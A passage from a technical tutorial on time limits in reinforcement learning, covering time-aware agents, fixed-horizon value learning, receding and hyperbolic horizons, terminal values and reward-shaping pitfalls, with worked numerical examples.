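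Many algorithms fall between these extremes and combine rewards from several steps with a later estimate. *Learning Policies with External Memory* reports that Sarsa(λ), one such algorithm, often does very well in partially observable tasks where Q-learning does poorly. But better estimates don't let a memoryless policy distinguish time steps that look the same. In the Last Moment problem with T = 3, a Monte Carlo learner can learn exactly how much each memoryless policy earns, but the best of them still earns 0.

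### The comparison on 19 control tasks

In larger tasks, it is hard to work out by hand how much hiding the remaining time hurts performance. To measure this, Pardo and colleagues (2018) compared time-aware and time-unaware PPO on 19 control tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, using the same ten random seeds for both. Both versions treated the time limit as a real ending, so the comparison applies to tasks that actually end at the limit. They ran the full comparison once with γ = 0.99 and once with γ = 1.

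With γ = 0.99, the time-aware and time-unaware agents often performed equally well at first. On simulated walking tasks such as Walker2d and Humanoid, the time-unaware agent improved for a while and then plateaued. Pardo and colleagues' explanation is that early in training, the agent falls over long before the time limit and so rarely reaches it. As the agent improves, more of its episodes reach the limit, and situations that look the same to it begin to produce different returns. With γ = 1, the time-unaware agent often did drastically worse. On Hopper, with a limit of 300 steps, it learned to stay in place and collect the small bonus for remaining upright.

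InvertedPendulum shows why the discount factor matters so much. In this task, a cart balances a pole for up to 1,000 steps, and each step with the pole up gives a reward of 1. If the agent never drops the pole, the correct values are as follows.

| Steps left | Value at γ = 0.99 | Value at γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100.0 | 1,000 |
| 500 | 99.3 | 500 |
| 100 | 63.4 | 100 |
| 10 | 9.6 | 10 |
| Average over the episode | 90.1 | 500.5 |

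Pardo and colleagues plotted the values the agents learned. The time-aware agent's estimates followed the correct curve, which is exponential with discounting and linear without it. The time-unaware agent slowly learned a constant value.

At γ = 0.99, a constant estimate of 90 is within about 10 of the correct value for the first 840 steps. At γ = 1, a constant estimate of 500 is wrong by about 500 at both ends of the episode. PPO adjusts its policy by comparing what followed an action with the value it had estimated beforehand. With a constant estimate of 500, early actions look far better than expected and late ones far worse, whether or not they were good.

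Bootstrapping can make the constant even less accurate. If the agent never drops the pole, the episode seems to end with probability 1/1,000 at each step. A one-step learning rule with γ = 1 therefore converges to the solution of v = 1 + 0.999v, which is v = 1,000. The agent would then predict a full episode's reward even at the last step. PPO blends estimates over several steps, so neither 500 nor 1,000 predicts its constant exactly.

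The experiment is old and covers only one algorithm and one family of simulated tasks, but *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still cites it as the demonstration that adding time to the state improves performance. In *Chronocooked*, Pednekar, Garrido-Pérez and colleagues (2026) mention newer studies, on different tasks, in which agents became more efficient or robust when they received the time left in the episode or the waiting time that a task required. Practitioners have adopted the idea too. One training configuration published on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, adds the remaining time to the input and sets γ to 0.9999. This gives an effective horizon of 10,000 steps, so hiding the remaining time could hurt performance considerably.

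### When hiding the clock does little harm

Time-unaware agents often still perform reasonably well, and Pardo and colleagues suggest several reasons. The limit may be so long that the agent rarely reaches it, as in many Atari games with a limit of five minutes. The agent may also be unlikely to encounter the same state with different amounts of time remaining. If a robot passes each point on a track only once and at a steady speed, its position already indicates the time.

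That robot's observations contain a kind of clock, and even an agent without memory can make one for itself. In *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019) trained agents to look at a screen, observe an interval of 10 to 100 frames between two flashes, and then wait equally long before looking at a target. An agent without memory learned the task, though more slowly and less accurately than one with memory. After the first flash, the agent without memory moved its gaze along a fixed path, so the position of its gaze at the second flash showed how much time had passed. A time-unaware delivery robot could do something similar by moving slowly along a wall while it waits.

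A small discount factor also reduces the confusion. With γ = 0.9, the value of balancing the pole stays within 1 point of its maximum of 10 until about 22 steps remain, so a constant estimate is nearly right for most of the episode. But lowering γ changes the task. At γ = 0.9, a reward 50 steps away counts for about half a percent of its size, so an agent may never learn to prepare that far ahead when it needs to.

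None of these conditions guarantees that the agent acts well at the end. A policy can have a high average score across 1,000 steps and still choose the wrong actions in the last ten. If those ten steps matter to the designer, a high average is weak evidence that the agent doesn't need to observe the remaining time.

### Remaining time, elapsed time and fractions

The simplest remedy is to add the time to the agent's input. The designer then has to decide what number to add.

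*Single or Multiple Policies for Phase-Structured Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) proves that a task whose rules change on a schedule becomes an ordinary Markov decision process, with rules that don't change over time, when a suitable variable is added to the state. The variable must determine which rules apply at the current step, and its next value must depend only on its present value. The remaining time k meets both requirements, since its next value is always k−1 and the episode ends when it reaches zero. In a task with repeating phases, the current phase and the time since it began are enough, so the agent doesn't need the full step count.

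Elapsed time can't replace remaining time if the limit varies. If one shift lasts 10 steps and another 14, then after seven steps the robot has three left in the first shift and seven in the second. It should stay at the door in the first and drive back in the second. Pardo and colleagues therefore recommend the remaining time as the more general choice.

Software libraries represent time differently. The wrapper described in Gymnasium's *Observation Wrappers* adds the number of steps taken so far to the observation, although a parameter note describes it as the steps remaining. The wrapper in *Source code for sb3_contrib.common.wrappers.time_feature*, from SB3-Contrib, an add-on to a popular collection of learning algorithms, adds the fraction of the episode that remains, which falls from 1 to 0. A developer who moves an agent from one wrapper to the other has to reverse the direction of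 the time feature.

A fraction suits neural networks, which tend to learn poorly when one input is far larger than the rest. In Gymnasium's example, an unscaled step count rises to 500 while the other inputs are around 0.03. But if the time limit varies, the fraction is ambiguous again. "Three tenths left" means three steps in a ten-step shift and six in a twenty-step shift, and the robot should go back for another parcel only in the longer shift. The designer can avoid this by dividing every remaining time by the same constant, such as the longest limit, or by giving the agent the limit as a second input. Scaling also makes single steps hard to tell apart. On Pardo and colleagues' scale from −1 to 1, one step out of 1,000 changes the input by only 0.002, so the network has to respond sharply to that change if the best action differs between four steps left and three.

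An agent that can see the clock may also memorise a fixed list of actions and fail when anything unexpected happens. SB3-Contrib includes a test mode that freezes the clock to detect this. Its description gives the frozen value as 0, which would make the agent act as if time were up, but the code sets it to 1, so the agent acts as if the whole episode still lay ahead.

### Agents that keep their own count

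An agent with memory can learn to track time without being given it. Deverett and colleagues' other agent used an LSTM, a neural network that carries information from one step to the next. It reproduced the intervals almost perfectly, including lengths that were not in its training. Its internal activity rose steadily during the interval and then fell at the same rate, reaching its starting level when it was time to act. In *Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent* (2025), PPO agents with memory learned to mark every second, third, fourth or fifth frame of a video, depending on the interval they were trained on.

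Longer or more exact counts are harder. Pednekar and colleagues built a kitchen in which an oven runs for a set number of steps but gives no sign of how long it has been on. In the basic task, an agent can check the oven at every step without penalty, so it needs no sense of time. A harder version rewards the agent only for opening the oven at exactly the right step, for targets of between 2 and 15 steps. Most runs failed with only one or two targets, even for agents with memory. When a range of steps counted as correct, all the models with memory reached the last stage of training, which had five targets, though some did much better there than others. The agent without memory never got beyond one target. The kitchen had at most 15 cells, which may have left that agent little room to use its own movements as a clock, as Deverett and colleagues' agent had done.

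These tasks also reward timing more directly than a time limit does. In a 1,000-step episode, an agent has to keep count for 999 steps before the count becomes useful, and it also has to discover that counting helps. Pardo and colleagues accept that memory can partly make up for not observing the time, but point out that supplying the time is much simpler and makes the learned policy easier to diagnose.

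An internal step count also tracks time accurately only if all steps last equally long. *Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics* (2026) examines robots whose cameras don't always deliver images at the same rate. One task requires holding down a button for 3.0 to 3.5 seconds. At the training rate of ten images per second, that is 30 to 35 images. At five per second, a robot that counts to 30 holds the button for six seconds. Policies that react only to the current image failed this task at every image rate. The paper's best method combines memory with the measured time between images. Averaged over all tasks and image rates, it succeeded 77.5% of the time with one type of robot policy, compared with 62.1% for the strongest alternative that also received those measurements. For an agent with a deadline in seconds, the equivalent precaution is to supply the seconds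 left instead of the number of steps.

### A clock for the value estimate only

PPO trains a policy that picks actions along with a critic that estimates their value. Only training requires the critic, so it can use information that the policy won't have later. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (2025) studies this arrangement for hidden information in general. In some of its experiments, the critic receives an extra signal and a summary of the agent's history, while the policy receives only the history.

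A critic that receives the remaining time as its extra signal no longer has to average over situations with different amounts of time left. This suits tasks in which the value depends on the time but the best action doesn't. A pole needs balancing in the same way at every step, even though the value of the state falls from 1,000 to 1 over the episode. Similarly, in the Two-Goal Gridworld, the critic can learn that a cell two moves from the goal is worth nothing with one step left, so the goal no longer raises the value of cells from which the agent can't reach it in time. The policy can then follow the same rule at every step without receiving the time as an input.

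*Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2021) raises two doubts about critics that receive the state and the step number. Nobody had proved that their estimates are correct on average for an agent that acts on its history, and the extra input may make it harder for a critic to generalise. The first doubt does not arise if the policy uses only the current situation and only the remaining time is hidden, because the two together then determine the expected return. The second applies to any agent that receives the time as an input.

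A better critic does not make the policy time-aware. In the Last Moment problem with T = 2, it could help the agent find the random policy that earns 0.25, but the agent still couldn't wait for the last step and earn 1. This limitation can be an advantage in an open-ended task, because a policy without a clock or a memory can't behave differently just because a training episode is about to end. The designer would still have to stop the critic from treating the training cut-off as the end of the task.

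## Value functions for a fixed number of future steps

A fixed-horizon value is the expected total reward over the next h steps, regardless of the current time step. The delivery robot's next three steps have such a value early or late in a shift, or in a job without shifts. If the environment doesn't change with time, the value with k steps left in an episode equals the fixed-horizon value for h = k. An agent that learns the values for every horizon up to the episode's length therefore has all the values a time-aware agent needs.

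In *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning*, De Asis, Chan and colleagues (2019) built learning algorithms on these values for both time-limited and open-ended tasks. They mainly aimed to make learning more stable, rather than to improve behaviour near a deadline.

### Learning each horizon from the one below it

The basic algorithm keeps a separate estimate Vʰ for each horizon from 1 up to a final horizon H. When the agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r, the algorithm updates all of them:

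Vʰ(s) ← Vʰ(s) + α [ r + γ Vʰ⁻¹(s′) − Vʰ(s) ]

The step size α sets how far each estimate moves towards its target. To update Vʰ, this rule uses the next state's estimate for one step fewer, Vʰ⁻¹, whereas ordinary bootstrapping would use Vʰ again. V⁰ is exactly zero, as in backward induction. Since every sum is finite, γ can be 1 even if the task never ends.

Suppose the robot starts at the door with a parcel and follows the always-repeat policy. All estimates start at zero, α is 0.5 and γ is 1. The table gives the new estimates for the state the robot has just left.

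| What the robot does | State it leaves | h = 1 | h = 2 | h = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands over the parcel (5) | Door, loaded | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Drives back (−1) | Door, empty | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Loads a parcel (0) | Depot, empty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drives to the door (−1) | Depot, loaded | −0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Hands over the parcel (5) | Door, loaded | 3.75 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

In the fourth row, the one-step target is −1, so the one-step estimate moves halfway to it, to −0.5. The one-step estimate for being at the door with a parcel is already 2.5, so the two-step target is −1 + 2.5 = 1.5, and the two-step estimate moves to 0.75. If the robot keeps going, its one-, two- and three-step estimates for being loaded at the depot converge to −1, 4 and 3.

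Subtracting each of these values from the next gives −1, 5 and −1, which are the rewards for driving, handing over and driving back. De Asis and colleagues point out that fixed-horizon values show exactly when each reward is expected, whereas a single discounted value combines the rewards from all future steps. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) uses the same learning rule to explain policies one future step at a time.

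To choose actions, the agent needs a value for each action in each state. Fixed-horizon Q-learning stores Qʰ(s,a) and uses the target r + γ max Qʰ⁻¹(s′,a′), where the maximum is over the actions available in the next state. This is backward induction using observed transitions instead of a known model.

### Why no estimate depends on itself

Value estimates can grow without limit when ordinary bootstrapping is combined with function approximation and off-policy learning, a combination researchers call the deadly triad. Function approximation computes values from a shared set of weights, so changing one state's value also changes others. Off-policy learning evaluates one policy using data gathered by another.

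In a standard example of divergence, the program represents the values of two states as w and 2w. All rewards are zero, so the correct w is zero, but the data contain only moves from the first state to the second. The ordinary rule changes w to w + α(2γw − w). When an update raises the first state's value toward its target, it also raises the target by nearly twice as much if γ is close to 1. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, every update multiplies w by 1.098, so a weight that starts at 1 passes 11,000 after 100 updates.

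With fixed horizons, each horizon has its own weight and the rule becomes wʰ ← wʰ + α(2γwʰ⁻¹ − wʰ). Because w⁰ is zero, w¹ shrinks by a tenth at every update. If all the other weights start at 1, w² climbs to 1.24 over the first five updates, while w¹ is still large, and then falls towards zero. The weight for each later horizon settles once the weight for the horizon below it has settled. Errors can't keep growing through a feedback loop, because no weight appears in its own target.

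The weights can still become large during training. In this example, w¹⁰ passes 100 before it comes down, because each horizon almost doubles the error from the horizon below. Separate horizons guarantee that the errors eventually disappear here, but stopping training early could still leave very poor estimates.

De Asis and colleagues proved two convergence theorems for fixed-horizon Q-learning. One covers values that are linear in a set of features. It assumes that

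- the features are bounded and linearly independent;
- a fixed policy gathers the data and tries every action, and its long-run behaviour doesn't depend on where it starts;
- the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate;
- the average squared error at each horizon, measured at the best actions and multiplied by γ², is smaller than the average squared error at the next horizon.

The last assumption requires value estimates for shorter horizons to be fairly accurate already. The two-state example violates it at the start but still converges, so the assumption is not always necessary. The fixed data-gathering policy is a more practical limitation, since agents usually change how they act as they learn. De Asis and colleagues suggest that a similar result should hold if the policy changes smoothly with the weights.

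Their other theorem allows neural networks, but it assumes that training always gets within a distance δ of its target function. It also requires each training step to make some minimum progress until learning stops. As De Asis and colleagues acknowledge, a neural network can get stuck before it comes close to its target, so the theorem doesn't guarantee accurate values in practice.

### The cost of learning every horizon

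An agent with a final horizon of 100 must make 100 updates at every step. Richard Sutton described the one-step procedure in 1988 but did not test it, because its computation and storage grow in proportion to the horizon. Modern hardware can do the updates in parallel, and a neural network can produce all the values as separate outputs of the same hidden layers.

For a fixed policy, the agent can also reduce computation by adding up n observed rewards and then bootstrapping from horizon h−n, instead of bootstrapping after one step. With H = 100 and n = 10, it needs value functions only for the ten horizons 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100. De Asis and colleagues count n − 1 + H/n operations per step, which gives 19 instead of 100. This count is lowest when n = √H, so 19 is the minimum for H = 100.

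This saving disappears when the agent has to find the best actions, because the best action can differ from one horizon to the next. An empty-handed robot at the door should drive back if it is planning four steps ahead and wait if it is planning three. Suppose the robot learns only horizons 2 and 4. It can estimate the best four-step reward from two observed steps only if the second step was the best action for horizon 3. The robot has no estimates for horizon 3, so it can't tell whether it took that action.

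De Asis and colleagues measured how much this matters in 1,000 random 8×8 grids with rewards between −3 and 3. They computed the best action for every horizon up to 64 and compared it with the best action for 64. The two differed mostly at short horizons, as the turnpike results suggest. They therefore proposed learning the first few horizons one at a time and skipping between horizons after that, but did not test this as an algorithm.

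A similar difficulty arises in ordinary Q-learning from stored data. One-step bootstrapping lets small errors accumulate over a long task, while following the recorded actions for several steps builds their mistakes into the target. In *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) choose between the two at each step. Their method follows a recorded action only if its current estimated value is at least as high as that of the best of several actions sampled from a policy that imitates the data. They report better results than earlier methods on long tasks. *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching* (2026) also argues against using the same number of steps everywhere, because a uniform number steadies learning in long tasks but obscures short-range decisions. The paper calls this number a "fixed horizon", although it only sets when bootstrapping begins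 and does not limit which rewards count.

### A counterexample, a maze and a lunar lander

De Asis and colleagues first tested stability on Baird's counterexample, a seven-state problem on which ordinary off-policy bootstrapping is known to diverge. One action leads to one of the first six states at random, and the other leads to the seventh. All rewards are zero, and the policy being evaluated always goes to the seventh state. They used γ = 0.99, H = 100 and 1,000 runs of 10,000 steps. The weights for horizon 100 grew at first, much as in the two-state example, and then consistently converged, giving every state a value of zero.

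In the second test, De Asis and colleagues examined how far ahead an agent should plan when its actions are unreliable. In the slippery maze, a random move replaces the chosen one 75% of the time, and every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the exit. The shortest path takes 14 steps, but an optimal policy needs 61.77 on average. They ran undiscounted fixed-horizon Q-learning for 100 episodes, using horizons of 8, 16, 32 and 48, and averaged the results over 100 runs.

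Agents with a horizon of 16 reached the exit considerably faster than agents with any other horizon. With a horizon of 8, every action at the start is worth −8 because the exit is at least 14 steps away, so the agent has no reason to prefer one direction. Longer horizons include more random movement, which makes the estimates noisier. The comparison covers only 100 episodes with constant step sizes, so it is better evidence about learning speed than about which horizon would be best with accurate values. Ordinary Q-learning performed about equally well with each of four comparable discount factors, possibly because discounting still includes some noise from distant steps.

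The third test used neural networks in LunarLander, a simulated landing task. De Asis and colleagues compared fixed-horizon Q-learning with H = 64 against DQN, a widely used form of Q-learning with a neural network. They tried several network sizes, learning rates and discount factors, then ran each algorithm 30 times for 500,000 frames. The fixed-horizon agent improved more steadily than DQN and varied much less between runs. With γ = 1, DQN diverged immediately.

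The published comparison leaves out target networks, slowly updated copies of the value network that designers often add to DQN for stability. Adding them helped DQN slightly, but it still performed well below the fixed-horizon agent. But the result doesn't isolate the benefit of avoiding feedback. All 64 horizons shared hidden layers, so changing one horizon's estimate could also change its target. Learning 64 related predictions may also have helped the network find useful features, as De Asis and colleagues suggest.

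### Shrinking and receding horizons

In both the maze and LunarLander, the agent chose every action from its estimates for the final horizon H. It therefore looked H steps ahead at every step, which is called a receding horizon. In a time-limited task, the agent should instead use horizon k when k steps remain.

Agents with shrinking and receding horizons can use identical values and still act differently. In the Last Moment problem, the agent should jump into the trap only on the final step. Over two steps, jumping now earns 1 − 1 = 0, while staying now and jumping next earns 1. An agent with a shrinking horizon stays when two steps remain, then uses its one-step values and jumps. An agent with a receding horizon of 2 looks two steps ahead every time, so it always stays and plans to jump on the next step.

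In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) describe a similar problem with no deadline. At each step, an agent can either collect a reward, which it can do only once, or wait for a slightly larger one. The reward is 2/3 at the second step, 3/4 at the third, and so on towards 1. An agent that always looks two steps ahead waits forever and earns nothing. An agent that discounts at γ = 0.9 takes the 3/4, because 4/5 one step later is worth only 0.72.

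Lattimore and Hutter call an agent's way of weighting rewards time-consistent if the agent never wants to change its plan merely because time has passed. They prove that for this to hold, the weights the agent uses at a later step must be proportional to the weights it originally gave the same dates. The table below applies their test to dates 2 and 3.

| How the agent weights rewards | Weights seen from step 1 | Weights seen from step 2 | Proportional? |
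|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking horizon that ends at step 3 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | Yes |
| Receding horizon of 2 steps | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | No |
| Discount factor γ | γ, γ² | 1, γ | Yes |

The agent with the receding horizon gives the step-3 reward no weight at step 1 but full weight at step 2. Lattimore and Hutter show that if the weights depend only on the delay, ordinary discounting with a constant γ is the only time-consistent choice. This is a discrete version of a result the economist Robert Strotz published in 1955. For agents with a known lifetime, *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) avoids the inconsistency by counting reward up to a fixed final step.

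An agent could also try to predict its own later decisions. But tomorrow's decision will depend on one day beyond today's horizon, and each decision after that will depend on one more day. *Time consistency and moving horizons for risk measures* (2009) explains that accounting for all these days extends the plan indefinitely, so the agent no longer has a moving horizon.

Committing to the plan prevents the endless delay but can reduce the total reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Step Transition Predictions* (2026) compares receding-horizon planning with a protocol that carries out a fixed sequence of actions in each block of time. An agent that committed to a two-step plan in Lattimore and Hutter's problem would earn 2/3 instead of 0. In a ten-step Last Moment problem, the same agent would jump at the second step because its plan ignores what happens after the jump. It would then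 lose 1 on each of the remaining eight steps, for a total of −7, whereas never jumping earns 0.

Receding horizons often work well in practice. Lattimore and Hutter note that game-playing programs commonly search a fixed number of moves ahead and that serious inconsistency seems rare, presumably because few games reward waiting in this way. In an open-ended task, an agent with a receding horizon also never reaches the last step of its plan, so it has less opportunity to sacrifice its future condition for a final reward. But the horizon has to be long enough. A robot that always looks three steps ahead will wait at the customer's door forever, because a round trip to deliver another parcel takes four steps.

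Ordinary discounting avoids the inconsistency but still requires choosing how far ahead to look. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* points out that for every effective horizon, some task requires a longer one.

### Learning over many discount factors

An agent that learns with several discount factors at once gets value estimates over different timescales without a sharp cut-off. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, used this to approximate hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies a reward t steps away by 1/(1+κt). Psychologists have found that hyperbolic discounting describes many choices by people and animals better than a constant discount factor does. With κ = 1, an agent prefers $1 now to $1.10 at the next step, but prefers $1.10 after 366 steps to $1 after 365.

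A hyperbolic value can't simply bootstrap from the next state's hyperbolic value, because no single factor converts the next state's reward weights into the current state's. With κ = 1, rewards at the next two steps have weights 1/2 and 1/3. From the next state, the same rewards have weights 1 and 1/2. Multiplying these by 1/2 gives the correct first weight, but the second becomes 1/4 instead of 1/3.

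Fedus and colleagues solved this by writing the hyperbolic discount 1/(1+t) as the average of γᵗ over all γ between 0 and 1. For a fixed policy, the hyperbolic value is therefore an average of ordinary discounted values. An agent can learn each of these by bootstrapping and use a finite set of them to approximate the average. In a test where the agent chose between short paths with small rewards and long, riskier paths with larger ones, this approximation had a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best single discount factor tested.

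Fedus and colleagues then added the method to Rainbow, a strong Q-learning agent for Atari games, and improved its score on 14 of 19 games. But an agent that learned the same set of values and chose its actions with a single discount factor did nearly as well, so the improvement seems to come from learning several predictions at once, which may give the network better features, rather than from acting on hyperbolic values. The researchers ran each agent only three times per game.

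The hyperbolic agent can also put off a better reward endlessly. Its policy depends only on the state, so it weighs delays afresh at every step, like an agent with a receding horizon. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) reports an agent of this kind that kept collecting a small immediate reward while planning to leave for a better one at the next step. This happened at κ = 1.8 but at none of the other values tested.

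Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, argue that the agent should keep measuring delays from the start of the episode. The discount for one further step then changes over the episode. At κ = 1, it is 1/2 at the start and 10/11 nine steps later, so the optimal policy depends on the time step. They compute such policies by backward induction over a known finite horizon and report that their time-dependent version outperforms the approach of Fedus and colleagues, including on Atari games.

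A designer may not know in advance which discount factors will be useful. In *Gamma-Nets*, Sherstan, Dohare and colleagues (2019) trained a single value estimator that takes γ as an input, so it can make predictions for any timescale. They recommend giving it both γ and the effective horizon 1/(1−γ), because γ differs little between long timescales and 1/(1−γ) differs little between short ones. In one test, the estimator predicted the speed of a robot arm's shoulder while a person steered the arm around a wire maze. It was more accurate than separately trained estimators at three of four timescales and slightly less accurate at the longest. These experiments tested predictions for fixed policies, so they don't show whether an agent can use the estimates to choose better actions.

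The best action can depend on how many steps ahead an agent looks, so the agent needs a way to choose a timescale. Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which one path yields an immediate reward of 10 and another yields 0, then 50, then −50. An agent that looks one step ahead prefers the first path, but with two steps it prefers the second, and with three it prefers the first again. With discounting, the second path is better only for γ between about 0.28 and 0.72.

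Their agent learns values for ten discount factors and adjusts the weight on each in every state. They tested it on three grid tasks in sequence. The best single discount factors corresponded to effective horizons of 16 to 32 steps in the first task and 128 in the third. The third task included a large reward that disappeared after 2,116 steps. The agent adapted to each task and collected the large reward in every run. But in five runs of the third task, it put most weight on discount factors that performed poorly on their own, and it was less consistent at collecting the smaller rewards that remained. The method also relied on tables of values for small grids. Its inputs were the agent's position and orientation, so it could learn to favour a longer timescale in some places, but it couldn't switch timescales as the deadline for the large reward approached.

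*Time Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Reinke, 2020) uses sets of values to let an agent adjust to a new time limit without further training. With fixed-horizon values, the agent may only need to start from a different horizon. A robot that has learned values for every horizon up to 14 can start a ten-step shift from horizon 10 and a fourteen-step shift from horizon 14, then count down with each step.

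## Costs that fall after the last step

An agent that uses fixed-horizon values and shortens the horizon by one at each step ignores rewards and penalties after the last step. As the end approaches, it places a higher value on actions that bring reward now and penalties later, because fewer of the penalties fall within the remaining steps.

Suppose that running a machine hot gives a reward of 5 now and a penalty of 1 in each of the next ten steps, for a net loss of 5. With k steps left, including the current one, at most k−1 of those penalties fall within the episode.

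| Steps left (k) | Costs before the end | Costs after the end | Gain that the agent counts | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 or more | 10 | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| 8 | 7 | 3 | −2 | −5 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| 5 | 4 | 6 | 1 | −5 |
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 3 | −5 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 5 | −5 |

A hot run breaks even with six steps left and increases the agent's return with five or fewer. If the costs of separate runs add together, the agent will run the machine hot at each of the last five steps, for a total gain of 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. The machine's owner loses 25, since the five runs earn 25 and cost 50. Of that 50, 40 arrives after the episode has ended.

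Even a very cautious agent would do this, because its objective doesn't include the damage. The car in the queue accepted a chance of collision because the safe option had become too slow, but the machine example involves no uncertainty.

Heavy discounting can produce the same mistake without a deadline. If γ is below about 0.87, the ten later costs, once discounted, add up to less than 5, so a hot run looks worthwhile at every step. A designer would probably notice that quickly, but with a time limit and no discounting, the agent runs the machine properly for the first 995 steps of a 1,000-step episode.

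### The Hopper's photo finish

The time-aware Hopper follows this pattern when it dives at the end of its 300 steps. The simulator ends an episode if the robot drops too low, and Pardo and colleagues note that the fall would stop the robot if the simulation continued. The dive therefore gives up all the hopping that the robot could have done afterwards, but hopping after step 300 adds nothing to the objective.

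If only those 300 steps matter, the dive is correct, and calling it a fault requires naming a cost that the objective should have included. If the goal is to keep moving forward indefinitely, Pardo and colleagues call the diving policy "not viable". Diving raises the score, so the score can't be used to detect this problem.

Pardo and colleagues treated hopping as open-ended and bootstrapped at each cut-off. Their agent, trained in 200-step episodes, learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours, so neither the robot's body nor the short episodes force it to fall. For a physical robot, it is safer to assume that the hopping should continue, because the hardware normally has to keep working after the episode ends.

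### Giving the last state a value

The main fix is a terminal value, a reward F(s) that the agent receives at the end of the episode for the final state s. In backward induction, the designer replaces V₀(s) = 0 with V₀(s) = F(s) and keeps the rest of the calculation the same.

For the machine, F should equal minus the costs still to come when the episode ends. A hot run with k steps left, where k is at most 11, incurs 11−k of its costs after the end. With F included, the agent's total for a hot run is 5 − (k−1) − (11−k), which is −5 for every such k, so it never runs the machine hot.

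A terminal value can also give the agent a reason to prepare for what comes next. The delivery robot's best ten-step shift earned 7 and left it empty-handed at a customer's door with three steps to spare. Suppose another ten-step shift follows. Continuing the earlier table shows that the robot can earn at most 6 in that shift if it starts empty-handed at the door, and at most 10 if it starts at the depot with a parcel loaded. With these totals as terminal values, using the spare steps to drive back and load is worth −1 + 10 = 9, compared with 6 for staying put. The robot then earns 16 over the two shifts instead of 13, and 16 is also the most it could earn in a single twenty-step shift.

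In general, if F is exactly the best expected reward obtainable from each state onwards, an action that is optimal for the short problem is also optimal for the long one, however few steps remain. Bootstrapping at a training cut-off uses the same idea with a learned estimate in place of F. If the task does end and only the clean-up matters, F can be much simpler. A penalty for lying on the ground at step 300 would stop Hopper's dive if it exceeded the reward gained by diving.

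Terminal values are also common in model predictive control (MPC), control engineers' term for planning with a receding horizon. *Infinite-Horizon Value Function Approximation for Model Predictive Control* (2025) proposes a neural network that estimates the cost incurred after the last planned step. The controller adds this estimate to the cost of the planned steps.

### When the estimate is wrong

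The designer has to supply F, and the machine example shows how accurate it needs to be. If the designer charges only 0.5 for each unit of cost left over, when the true figure is 1, a hot run at the last step breaks even. At 0.4, the agent runs the machine hot whenever one or two steps remain. Charging too much can make the agent reject hot runs that are worth doing. A hot run that earns 12 and has the same later costs is worthwhile, but at a charge of 1.5 per unit the agent rejects it when six or fewer steps remain.

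The terminal value F can depend only on information in the state. If the state doesn't include wear, a worn machine and a new one get the same terminal value, so the agent still has an incentive to wear the machine out.

Errors in F don't average out, because an agent that maximises its return will tend to choose the states that F overrates. *Plan Online, Learn Offline* (2018) gives a bound on the damage for an agent that plans H steps ahead, acts once and plans again. If F is wrong by at most ε in any state, the agent loses at most

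2γᴴε / (1 − γᴴ)

of the optimal discounted return. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the bound is 198 for H = 1, about 19 for H = 10 and about 2.2 for H = 64. Longer plans count more of the actual rewards and discount F more heavily. Leaving F out altogether amounts to an error of up to 100 if rewards are at most 1, so even a rough estimate can give a much better guarantee than none.

An agent with a fixed end date doesn't get this protection at the last step, where it looks only one step ahead before it collects F. The bound also assumes that the agent accurately predicts the consequences of its actions. *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that errors in the agent's model of the environment do more damage as the plan gets longer, while errors in F do less. Designers rarely know the size of either error, so the paper's method blends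 value estimates from every step of the plan instead of using only the last. *EfficientTDMPC* (2026) similarly averages the predicted returns of plans of different lengths.

Learned estimates are often too high. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) compared the values learned by TD-MPC2, a planner of this kind, with the average return over 100 episodes and found persistent overestimation, which was worse in tasks with many controls to set at once. The paper connects this overestimation with TD-MPC2's failure to learn good policies in many humanoid walking tasks. TD-MPC2 does well in some tasks despite overestimating, so the size of the error alone doesn't predict how much the behaviour will suffer.

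### Terminal values that nobody chose

A designer can also add a terminal value by accident through reward shaping, which means adding rewards to guide an agent while it learns. In the standard form, the designer gives every state a score Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the result needs an extra condition in episodic tasks.

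Over N steps, the potentials of the intermediate states cancel, and the shaping rewards add up to γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). The agent can influence the last state s_N but not the starting state s₀. Grześ gives an example with two endings. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the first is worth 1000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the worse ending whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

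The delivery robot can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the designer wants to encourage loading and sets a potential of 3 for holding a parcel, with γ = 1. Loading then earns an extra 3 and handing the parcel over loses that 3, so the total reward for a completed delivery doesn't change. But after its second delivery, the robot can now drive back (−1), load a third parcel (+3) and keep it until the shift ends, which lowers its true total from 7 to 6.

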